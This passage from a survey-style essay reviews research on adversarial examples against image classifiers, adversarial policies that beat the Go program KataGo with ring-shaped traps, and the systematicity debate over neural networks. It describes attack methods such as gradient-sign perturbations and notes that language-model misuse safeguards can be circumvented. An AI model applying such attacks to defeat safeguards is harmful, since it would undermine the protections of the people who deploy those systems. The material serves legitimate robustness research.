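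If the loss stays small for every permitted change, no attack within the budget can succeed. But for a large network, nobody can compute exactly the largest loss that a permitted change can cause. Mądry and colleagues started their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and for each image it kept ending at nearly the same loss. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that similar attacks would not do much better. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack, therefore always refers to a particular attack, norm and budget.

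### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that can be checked by hand. Take a classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "cat". A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Let every weight have a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the attacker change each value by 1/255, a single step of brightness. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, all the changes push the score the same way, and together they move it by

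150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only

√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.0015

The aligned change has 388 times the effect of the random one, although both alter every value by the same amount. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that the picture shows a cat, raising it by 0.59 multiplies those odds by 1.8. An aligned change of 8/255 per value raises the score by 4.7 and multiplies the odds by about 110. Images are especially vulnerable because they have many inputs, and the effect of an aligned change grows with the number of inputs, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number.

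The explanation is clearly right for a model that is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks behave similarly close to a given image, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier. Their fast gradient sign method relies on this near-linearity. In a single step, it changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, and it reliably fooled the networks they tried. Training on random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, as the second sum would suggest.

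But deep networks are less linear than this account assumes. A ReLU network is exactly linear within a region where none of its units switches on or off. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* implies that an image and its altered version should lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they don't, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Small changes can still add up when the slopes vary along the way, so the general idea may still hold, but the sum is no longer exact.

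Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that such classifiers had not learned "the true underlying concepts" and likened them to a Potemkin village. The calculation supports a narrower claim, because the attack would work even if the weights combined the evidence as well as any linear weights could. The classifiers clearly haven't learned that a change finer than the camera's precision can't turn one animal into another. Ordinary training examples contain no pairs of images that would teach this, but adversarial training supplies them.

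The sum also doesn't explain why the weights have the values they do. Training gives weight to a pattern of pixels because the pattern helped to predict the label, so an attacker who uses the weights to choose a perturbation may be changing a pattern that carries information about the label.

### Features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose each image x has a correct label y, which is either +1 or −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as y. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an attacker has made y × f(x) as small as the permitted perturbation allows. A useful but non-robust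 feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can reverse its sign.

To find out whether such features exist in real data, the team took each training image, such as a picture of a dog, and chose a different class, such as "cat". They perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on the altered images with their new labels and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

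| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean images from a part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The version with fixed classes is the stricter test. When the classes are random, a perturbation might add a faint trace of the new class's visible appearance, and the network could learn from that. With fixed classes, where every dog is labelled "frog", a network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost nothing right.

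The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. These non-robust features predict the class well enough for a network to classify by them alone, although people don't use them. They also explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another, even one trained on different images. If both networks have learned the same non-robust features, reversing those features affects both. Of the five network designs Ilyas and colleagues tested, those that learned most from the perturbed images were also the most vulnerable to attacks made for the original network.

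Eric Wallace's reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that networks can learn from a model's wrong labels without adversarial perturbation, so the new network in the original experiment may just have been copying the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted much of this description in their *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). A model that links green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass a frog, and a second model trained on its labels can pick up the same link. But the second model does well on real frogs only if the link holds in real photographs, which is what the original experiment was meant to show.

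Non-robust features are thus unusual but valid knowledge about the training distribution, though it is less clear how useful they are beyond it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images reduced to robust or non-robust features, using ordinary labels and also three methods that learn without labels. With robust features, every method reached at least 79% of the accuracy it achieved with natural images, while the lowest figure with non-robust features was 31%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts, useful mainly to a network that learns from class labels. According to *Natural Jammers* (2026), these features also mislead standard networks on some unaltered photographs that adversarially trained networks get right.

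*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that reflect artefacts of a data set from those that respond to small patterns accompanying meaningful ones. For example, a fine texture that occurs only on fur might look like noise when isolated in a perturbation, but it would still be part of what a cat looks like.

### Attacks that exploit one network's quirks

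Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained ten extra networks on the same task as the target network, then looked for perturbations that made the target answer wrongly while the ten still answered correctly. These attacks fooled the target 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary attacks. But only 0.8% of them also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary attacks.

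Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on ordinary attacks, using a different perturbation budget from Ilyas and colleagues, classified 23.7% of clean images correctly. One trained on the new attacks classified 2.5% correctly, well below chance, because it had learned to match the visible dogs and cats to their wrong labels. The new perturbations contained almost nothing useful for recognising the class in the new label.

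In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data have no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black from all-white images with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to +1, and a simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data. By the end of training it had also memorised the wrong labels, which made it so fragile that a change of 0.01 could reverse its answer on almost every test image.

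Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and the two findings are compatible. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common each kind is by testing attacks made for one network on four copies trained from other random seeds. If the copies' outputs also change, the attack has probably altered a feature they all use. Among very small perturbations, a sizeable share exploited quirks of the one network, while larger ones mostly altered shared features. The quirks were also easy to disturb. When the team slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images carrying attacks designed not to transfer, about 86% of them returned to the correct label, whereas images carrying ordinary attacks kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

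These quirks resemble the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found, and they are equally weak evidence of what a type of network can learn. But here an attacker searches for the inputs on which the copies disagree.

### How much of image space counts as a cat

Another proposed cause is that networks assign far too many images to each class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% sure that it showed a cat. They generated many such images and measured how many independent directions they varied in. The images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions possible for a CIFAR-10 image, while photographs of real cats varied in about 10. If a class fills nearly the whole space, any picture of a dog will be close to an image that the network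 classifies as a cat. Among 18 networks, those whose classes varied in fewer directions were more robust.

This account implies that the network lacks knowledge, because it hasn't learned where the class of cats ends. However, the measurement is not fully independent of the vulnerability it is meant to explain. The search starts from random noise, which varies in every direction. If a small adjustment can turn any noise into a "cat", the results will vary in nearly every direction too, so part of the high dimension may be adversarial vulnerability measured in another way.

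### Features that share dimensions

The remaining explanation concerns how a network stores features. A layer with 20 units has room for 20 directions at right angles to one another, and so for 20 features that don't affect each other. It can hold 100 if their directions are only roughly at right angles. This is superposition, and it works well as long as few of the features are present in any one input. The price is interference. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

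reading of j = strength of j + the sum over all other features i of (strength of i × overlap between i and j)

If 100 features are spread over 20 dimensions as evenly as possible, any two overlap by about 0.2, positively or negatively. Suppose one of them stands for "truck" and the network ignores any reading below 0.5. An ordinary image without a truck might contain two other features at full strength. These add at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 to the reading, and the network correctly ignores it. An attacker instead changes each of the 99 other features by only 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. The reading is then

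99 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99

and the network detects a truck, though the truck feature itself is still at zero. The total change has an L2 norm of only about 0.5, so this is about twice as effective as spending the same budget on the truck feature directly.

As in the linear classifier, the sum consists of many small aligned contributions, but this account also explains why unrelated parts of an image affect the score for "truck" at all. If it is right, the network may have learned everything it needs to know about trucks and still make the error, because its representation of trucks overlaps too much with its representations of other things.

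### Does superposition cause the attacks?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that represent 100 features in 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when they are rarer in the data, so they controlled superposition by training 30 networks with each feature present between 100% and 10% of the time. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In the networks they compared, interference was about twice as high without adversarial training.

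In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody yet has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Nobody can measure it directly either, so they used sparse autoencoders as a proxy. These are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The activity of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 was easier to rebuild, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, an attack with many steps also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. We would expect this from interference, but the count alone doesn't show that the extra features caused the errors.

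Only experiments in toy models directly support the claim that superposition makes networks vulnerable, which is the claim that matters most for explaining adversarial examples. The ResNet18 results support the reverse claim, that robustness reduces superposition, and they rely on a proxy.

A geometric account first released in October 2025 makes more exact predictions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task in which each class has its own group of inputs and the right answer is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. They could therefore recalculate the right answer after every perturbation and count only real errors. They derived the most effective attack from the directions in which a network stored the classes, and projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched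 it, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match, and random directions give 0). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

The same task suggests a different explanation of why attacks transfer, which is that networks arrange the classes in similar ways. When the inputs varied independently, networks with different seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the data had strong correlations, their arrangements were nearly the same, and 98% transferred.

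Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, and trained them on CIFAR-10. They checked whether the stored directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the true one and the attacker's target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between classes in that layer can't be the whole explanation, though there may be interference in earlier layers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

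Stevinson and colleagues also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature brittle. Ilyas and colleagues hold that brittleness depends on the data and on the changes the attacker is allowed to make. In the geometric account, the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which features are stored near it.

Elimadi (August 2026) tries to join the two explanations in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 30 strong features and 70 faint ones that stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer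 features to store.

The design makes this outcome likely. At the highest sparsity, about three strong features are active at a time, each with a value near 6, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attacker's budget is a tenth of the average length, or about 1, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2. The attacker can therefore change any faint feature by several times its maximum value, so keeping that feature does little to help a network trained against such attacks. The experiment shows that the two explanations can fit together. Testing whether they do in a real classifier would require identifying its non-robust features independently and then checking whether adversarial training removes them.

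## Do adversarial failures show that a model lacks the concept?

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that classifiers had not learned the concepts behind their labels. The argument is that someone who has the concept "dog" recognises dogs by what makes an animal a dog. Invisible noise does not change that, so it cannot mislead them. Since the noise does mislead the network, the network lacks the concept.

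The argument relies on people being immune to adversarial noise, and a fair test of that would need noise made for people. Nobody sees an ostrich in the altered photographs, but the attackers made that noise for a network. They can compute how each pixel affects a network's answer, which nobody can do for a brain. Networks can also resist noise made for another network, as they did with Nakkiran's specially selected attacks, yet nobody would infer that the network that resisted had the concept and the target did not.

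### Can such images mislead people?

The nearest substitute is noise that fools many different networks at once. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed perturbations against ten networks together, giving each network an extra layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. The viewers chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

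People made more mistakes on the perturbed images than on clean ones. To test whether this was only because noise makes a picture harder to read, the team also tried turning each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped noise was just as strong but no longer lined up with the animal, and it caused fewer mistakes. In another condition, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might have to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog after the team had perturbed the image towards "dog". They chose the class the perturbation targeted more often than chance.

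So the perturbations contained something that people use to recognise animals. They were visible, though, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the usual limit of 8. Viewers without a time limit generally still saw the original class. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may correct the initial error. Alternatively, unhurried viewers may also be vulnerable, but to attacks that nobody can find using networks without such feedback.

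Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks to design the perturbations. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The perturbations had L2 norms of up to 30, a range in which random noise hardly affects people's answers. For comparison, two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130.

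Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations from an adversarially trained network, at a budget of 30, led people to give an answer other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste can't fully explain the errors.

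A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but it is not small to the eye. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of such an image, it changes each one by

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077 of the full range,

or about 20 of the 255 steps. People can see a change of that size, and if the altered picture now has the outline and markings of a frog, a person who answers "frog" has arguably made no mistake.

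These experiments refute the general premise that small, calculated changes cannot redirect the judgement of someone who has the concept. They do not refute the narrower premise that imperceptible changes cannot do so, because none of them misled people with noise they could not see. The narrower premise still counts against ordinary networks. It is harder to use against adversarially trained ones, since Gaziv and colleagues found that disrupting people's judgements to the same degree took perturbations only about twice as large.

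### When the original label no longer fits

Robust accuracy counts every departure from the original label as an error, which assumes that the picture still shows the same thing after the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10. Their best network correctly classified 73.71% of the test images, then a record, under a standard set of attacks that could change each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. Three people then classified the 2,629 altered images that the network had misclassified.

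On average, the human raters got about 64% of the altered images right, roughly 25% lower than their score on the unaltered versions. The team added OpenAI's GPT-4 as a fourth rater and called an image invalid if no person had confidently given the original label and fewer than two of the four raters had given it at all. This made 727 of the images invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people had made the same wrong choice.

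If people would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had also trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data, and the fitted trend in robust accuracy levelled off near the same figure, however much computing power they assumed.

The agreement is suggestive, but all three raters belonged to the research team. The 90% also doesn't measure people's robustness, because the attacks targeted the network. The invalid images account for only 28% of the network's failures, and the other 1,902 images were still readable by the team's standard.

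### What robustness costs

Progress since then has been modest. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with models trained normally. The table shows the most robust model listed for each data set. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Data set and L∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images | Average loss of clean accuracy, same architecture |
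|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column covers only models for which Bunzel could find an ordinary version of exactly the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table may miss recent improvements.

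If ordinary networks recognised objects by the features that people use, training them to ignore faint noise should reduce their accuracy only slightly. The loss of accuracy suggests that they rely partly on non-robust features, which adversarial training removes without fully replacing. The loss may also reflect how hard adversarial training is, in which case more data and computing power should help, and they do, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance on CIFAR-10 with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

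Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another that people find equally easy. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs. Six people with no time limit stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern, while most of the five networks tested often did much worse, even with the lightest. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the team chose this pattern for its success against networks. A network trained on such patterns did much better, but in further tests, networks trained this way coped with patterns in new shapes and not in new colours. The networks seem to have learned something more specific than people, who can recognise a dog behind a screen of any colour.

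### Do robust networks sort images as people do?

A network could resist noise and still sort things into different categories from ours. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, point out that comparing overall accuracy is a lenient test of similarity, and that comparing answers image by image is much stricter.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made the stricter comparison on images designed to make the networks disagree. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and searched an image generator's inputs for ones that produced pictures two classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as a lion and as a race car. This produced 1,008 images, 168 for each of the six pairs of classifiers. Sixty people then chose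 between the two classifiers' labels, with ten people judging each image.

Each image was made using two of the four classifiers, one of which labels it "lion" and the other "race car". People had to choose between those two labels. On the images made using a given classifier, its label matched a person's between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other viewers predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average of 50% is not evidence against them, because it would be the same whatever people answered. A person's answer always matches exactly one classifier in the pair, and each classifier appears in the same number of pairs.

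The individual scores could have been very different. Reznik and colleagues simulated a case in which one classifier matched the average viewer, and it scored about 86% even on images meant to expose it. The other three would then have averaged about 38%. So the real result shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest, but not how far the four as a group were from people.

Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifiers were a little more than half as far above chance as people were. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people noticeably more often than the less robust ones.

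Even this comparison favours people, because the team kept images that robust classifiers disagreed about and did not select any because people disagreed about them. The 17 others were similar classifiers, so they were likely to do poorly on the same images. Many of the pictures also blend two objects, and adversarial training constrains a network's answers only for images close to real photographs. The study is good evidence that the classifiers place category boundaries differently from people, but weaker evidence that they fail to recognise an ordinary lion.

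The classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. If they had all learned the same alternative concept of a lion, they should have agreed with each other more than with people. Instead, many of their differences from people seem to be specific to each network, as the failures in the underspecification experiments were.

Whether a model "has the concept" can also depend on the question it is asked. Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, attacked models that answer questions about pictures. In one example, a model was asked two questions about a photograph under the same perturbation. It correctly answered whether the fruit in the photograph was cherries or peaches, but got the wrong answer when asked if a biscuit was to the left of a banana. The attacks often reduced accuracy more on questions about relations than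 on questions about objects, though not for every model and test. Random noise did not have the same effect.

### Beating a Go program that beats everyone

With images, people can dispute what the right answer is and whether anyone would have noticed the attacker's change. The board game Go avoids both problems because the rules decide who has won and an attacker can only make legal moves. Two players take turns placing black and white stones. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct play. Judging which groups are alive is a basic skill in Go.

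KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search examines possible continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its output, but could not see its weights. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo's search made ten million visits to positions per move.

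The attacking program is a poor player and loses to amateurs. It wins by building a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones, and then surrounding the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but keeps rating its position as winning until the attacker captures the whole ring. People can learn the trick and use it without a computer. According to the researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the trick also works against several other programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

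In a comment on the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's author reported that the program handles similar problems correctly when there is no large ring. In many of the misjudged positions, breaking the ring was enough to correct the evaluation, even when the other tactically important features stayed the same. These errors fit a method of judging groups that works for nearly every shape that comes up in self-play but fails on rings. If KataGo were making slips in applying a sound rule, the errors would not cluster around rings.

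If rarity were the only problem, training on positions with rings should fix it. KataGo's developer started adding such positions to the training games in December 2022, and the new versions defended well against the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against these versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They also tried their own defence, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

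| Defended program | New attack | Search visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% |

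The defences had some effect. After nine rounds the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against, and more search usually helped. For example, *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as much. But the last attack in the table took less than 5% of the computation that went into the defender. Language models are in a comparable position. Their safeguards can still be broken, though doing so takes increasing effort, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write in the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* that safeguards against biological and chemical misuse "can be consistently circumvented".

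To a person, the rings in these attacks are minor variations on one idea, and Tseng and colleagues judge them all about equally easy to defend against. A player who understands why the ring is in danger does not have to learn the defence again for each shape of the group inside it. The programs apparently did, even after training on many games in which rings decided the result. This is much stronger evidence of a missing concept than one misread photograph, because the programs had trained on relevant examples and their improvement still did not carry over to close variants.

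Tseng and colleagues conclude from the games that the programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. The games support a slightly weaker conclusion, that KataGo has no general concept of a living group, meaning one that correctly identifies whether a group is alive whatever its shape. KataGo has clearly learned a great deal about living groups, or it could not beat professionals. Its search applies the rules of capture exactly, but the network selects which continuations the search examines and rates how promising they are, so the exact rules help only if the search reaches the capture in time.

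It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond these programs. One possible cause was the convolutional network they all used, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. To test this, Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer instead, and ring attacks beat it too. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. In self-play, a program's opponent has the same blind spot, so it rarely exploits the program's mistakes about rings. If they are right, the failure is better evidence about how these programs were trained than about what a neural network can learn.

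## Can neural networks combine known parts in new ways?

The Go programs lost when familiar stones, groups and captures were arranged in unusual ways. Language constantly poses the same problem. Someone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", even on first hearing it. This property, where having one ability brings structurally related ones with it, is called systematicity. Engineers usually test for compositional generalisation, meaning correct responses to new combinations of familiar parts. Confusion between the two has muddled a dispute that began in 1988, because the dispute is partly about how networks behave and partly about what would explain that behaviour.

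### Why does nobody understand only half?

In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units whose knowledge lies in the weights between them. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), objected that this view doesn't explain a basic fact about minds, which is that people who can express one thought can also express related thoughts made of the same parts. A native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A traveller with a phrase book, by contrast, can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry is independent of the rest.

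The traditional explanation is that sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, then one rule covers four sentences with "loves", and anyone who masters it for one has mastered it for all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the argument to thoughts. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and they argued that the best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same mental symbols in a different arrangement. They expected animals to be systematic too, because they thought it would be very odd if an animal could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the reverse.

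In the networks Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, a unit or a group of units stood for a whole thought. One unit might be labelled "John loves the girl" and another "the girl loves John". Although the labels share words, the units have no parts in common, so a designer can include one and leave out the other. Inference has the same problem, since a network can infer P from "P and Q and R" but fail to infer P from "P and Q".

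Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that networks can behave systematically, though many people remember their argument as denying it. Networks can carry out the steps of a symbolic program, as connectionists themselves had pointed out. A designer could also make it a policy to build a unit for "b loves a" wherever there is one for "a loves b". They objected that this policy only stipulates the result, and that the connectionist must still explain "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds".

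Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the difference with a toy language like Gareth Evans's, but with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who had memorised all four would behave perfectly systematically. But if every speaker turned out to know exactly these four, memorisation would not explain why, because speakers could just as easily have memorised only three, whereas analysing the sentences into two names and a relation would explain it.

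McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge to connectionists as a dilemma. If they cannot explain why thought is systematic, they have no adequate theory of the mind. If they explain it with a network that runs a language of thought, they have shown how a brain could implement the symbolic theory but have offered no alternative to it.

### Symbols do not guarantee it either

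Paul Smolensky, one of the argument's chief opponents, accepted part of it. According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, he agreed that systematicity follows almost automatically from using symbols but takes considerable ingenuity to achieve in a network. His solution was a class of networks that represent a sentence by combining a vector for each word with a vector for the word's role.

David Chalmers objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument rules out too much. As Russin and colleagues explain, the argument rests on basic features of networks, and a network that implements a symbolic system has those features too. If they ruled out systematicity, they would also rule it out for symbolic systems that run on networks, which everyone agrees are possible. This objection is strong against the claim that networks cannot be systematic, but weaker against the claim about explanation, since Fodor and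 Pylyshyn could answer that the symbols explain why such a network is systematic.

Kenneth Aizawa applied the challenge to the symbolic theory itself, showing that a system can have symbols without being systematic. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a simple computer with symbols for John, Mary, Jane and loving. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. The computer builds its sentences from meaningful parts, as the symbolic theory requires, yet it cannot represent Mary loving John.

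Aizawa also thought that adding systematicity as an extra assumption did not help, and drew a comparison with ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, had to assume that their motions were tied to the Sun's. Copernicus did not need this assumption, because in his system the fact follows from the layout of the orbits. A connectionist who just requires networks to be systematic is in Ptolemy's position. A symbolic theorist who just forbids programs like the one in the computer example is in the same position, if that example is sound.

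Goodale and Mascarenhas respond to such examples by arguing that symbolic systems are systematic by default, and that blocking certain combinations makes them more complex. Aizawa's machine fits this description. With three names, a single rule with an open slot on either side of "loves" yields nine sentences, and excluding the reversals takes further restrictions. But this answer weakens the original claim, because systematicity now follows from symbols plus a preference for simple programs, and much of the explanation depends on that preference. If something in a network's training favoured treating all names alike, a connectionist could give an explanation of the same form. Experiments are needed to determine whether ordinary training does so.

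### Learning "jump" without "jump twice"

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni published SCAN, which became the standard test. The network has to translate commands into sequences of actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, done four times. The harder command "jump around right twice and walk thrice" therefore becomes eight rounds of TURN RIGHT, JUMP followed by three of WALK, or 19 actions.

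In the simplest version of SCAN, the test commands come from the same distribution as the training commands. In the "add jump" version, the training commands use "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations, but "jump" only by itself. The test commands use "jump" in combinations.

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, reran these tests with a standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. It made no errors on the simple version but got 99.27% of the commands wrong on "add jump".

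The explanation is probably much the same as for the network that copied even numbers. The training data are equally consistent with "jump" working like "walk" and with "jump" being a word that never combines with others. People prefer the first reading because they already know how verbs behave. The network was trained only on SCAN examples, in which "jump" was the only verb that never combined with other words. Its failure is good evidence that ordinary training does not bias a network towards treating all verbs alike, but weak evidence that a network could not learn to do so.

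### Practice on thousands of small languages

Lake and Baroni's remedy was to train the network specifically to combine words. Meta-learning trains a model on many small learning tasks so that it can learn a new task from a few examples. In meta-learning for compositionality, each task is a tiny invented language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. The following language is made up for illustration, but it resembles theirs.

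| Instruction | Output |
|---|---|
| mip | RED |
| tolo | BLUE |
| gar | GREEN |
| mip sen | RED RED RED |
| mip vok tolo | BLUE RED |
| mip vok tolo sen | BLUE BLUE BLUE RED |
| tolo vok gar sen | ? |

"Sen" repeats the colour before it three times, and "vok" swaps what is on either side of it. The sixth line shows that "sen" applies before "vok", so in the query "vok" has BLUE on its left and GREEN GREEN GREEN on its right, and the answer is GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE. The examples never show "gar" in a combination, so it has the same role as "jump".

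In each training episode, a program makes up a random language with four colour words and three function words like "sen" and "vok". It then writes up to 14 examples and ten queries in this language. The network receives the examples and one query as a single string and produces an answer, and backpropagation adjusts the weights. The network must also reproduce the examples' outputs, which gives it practice looking them up.

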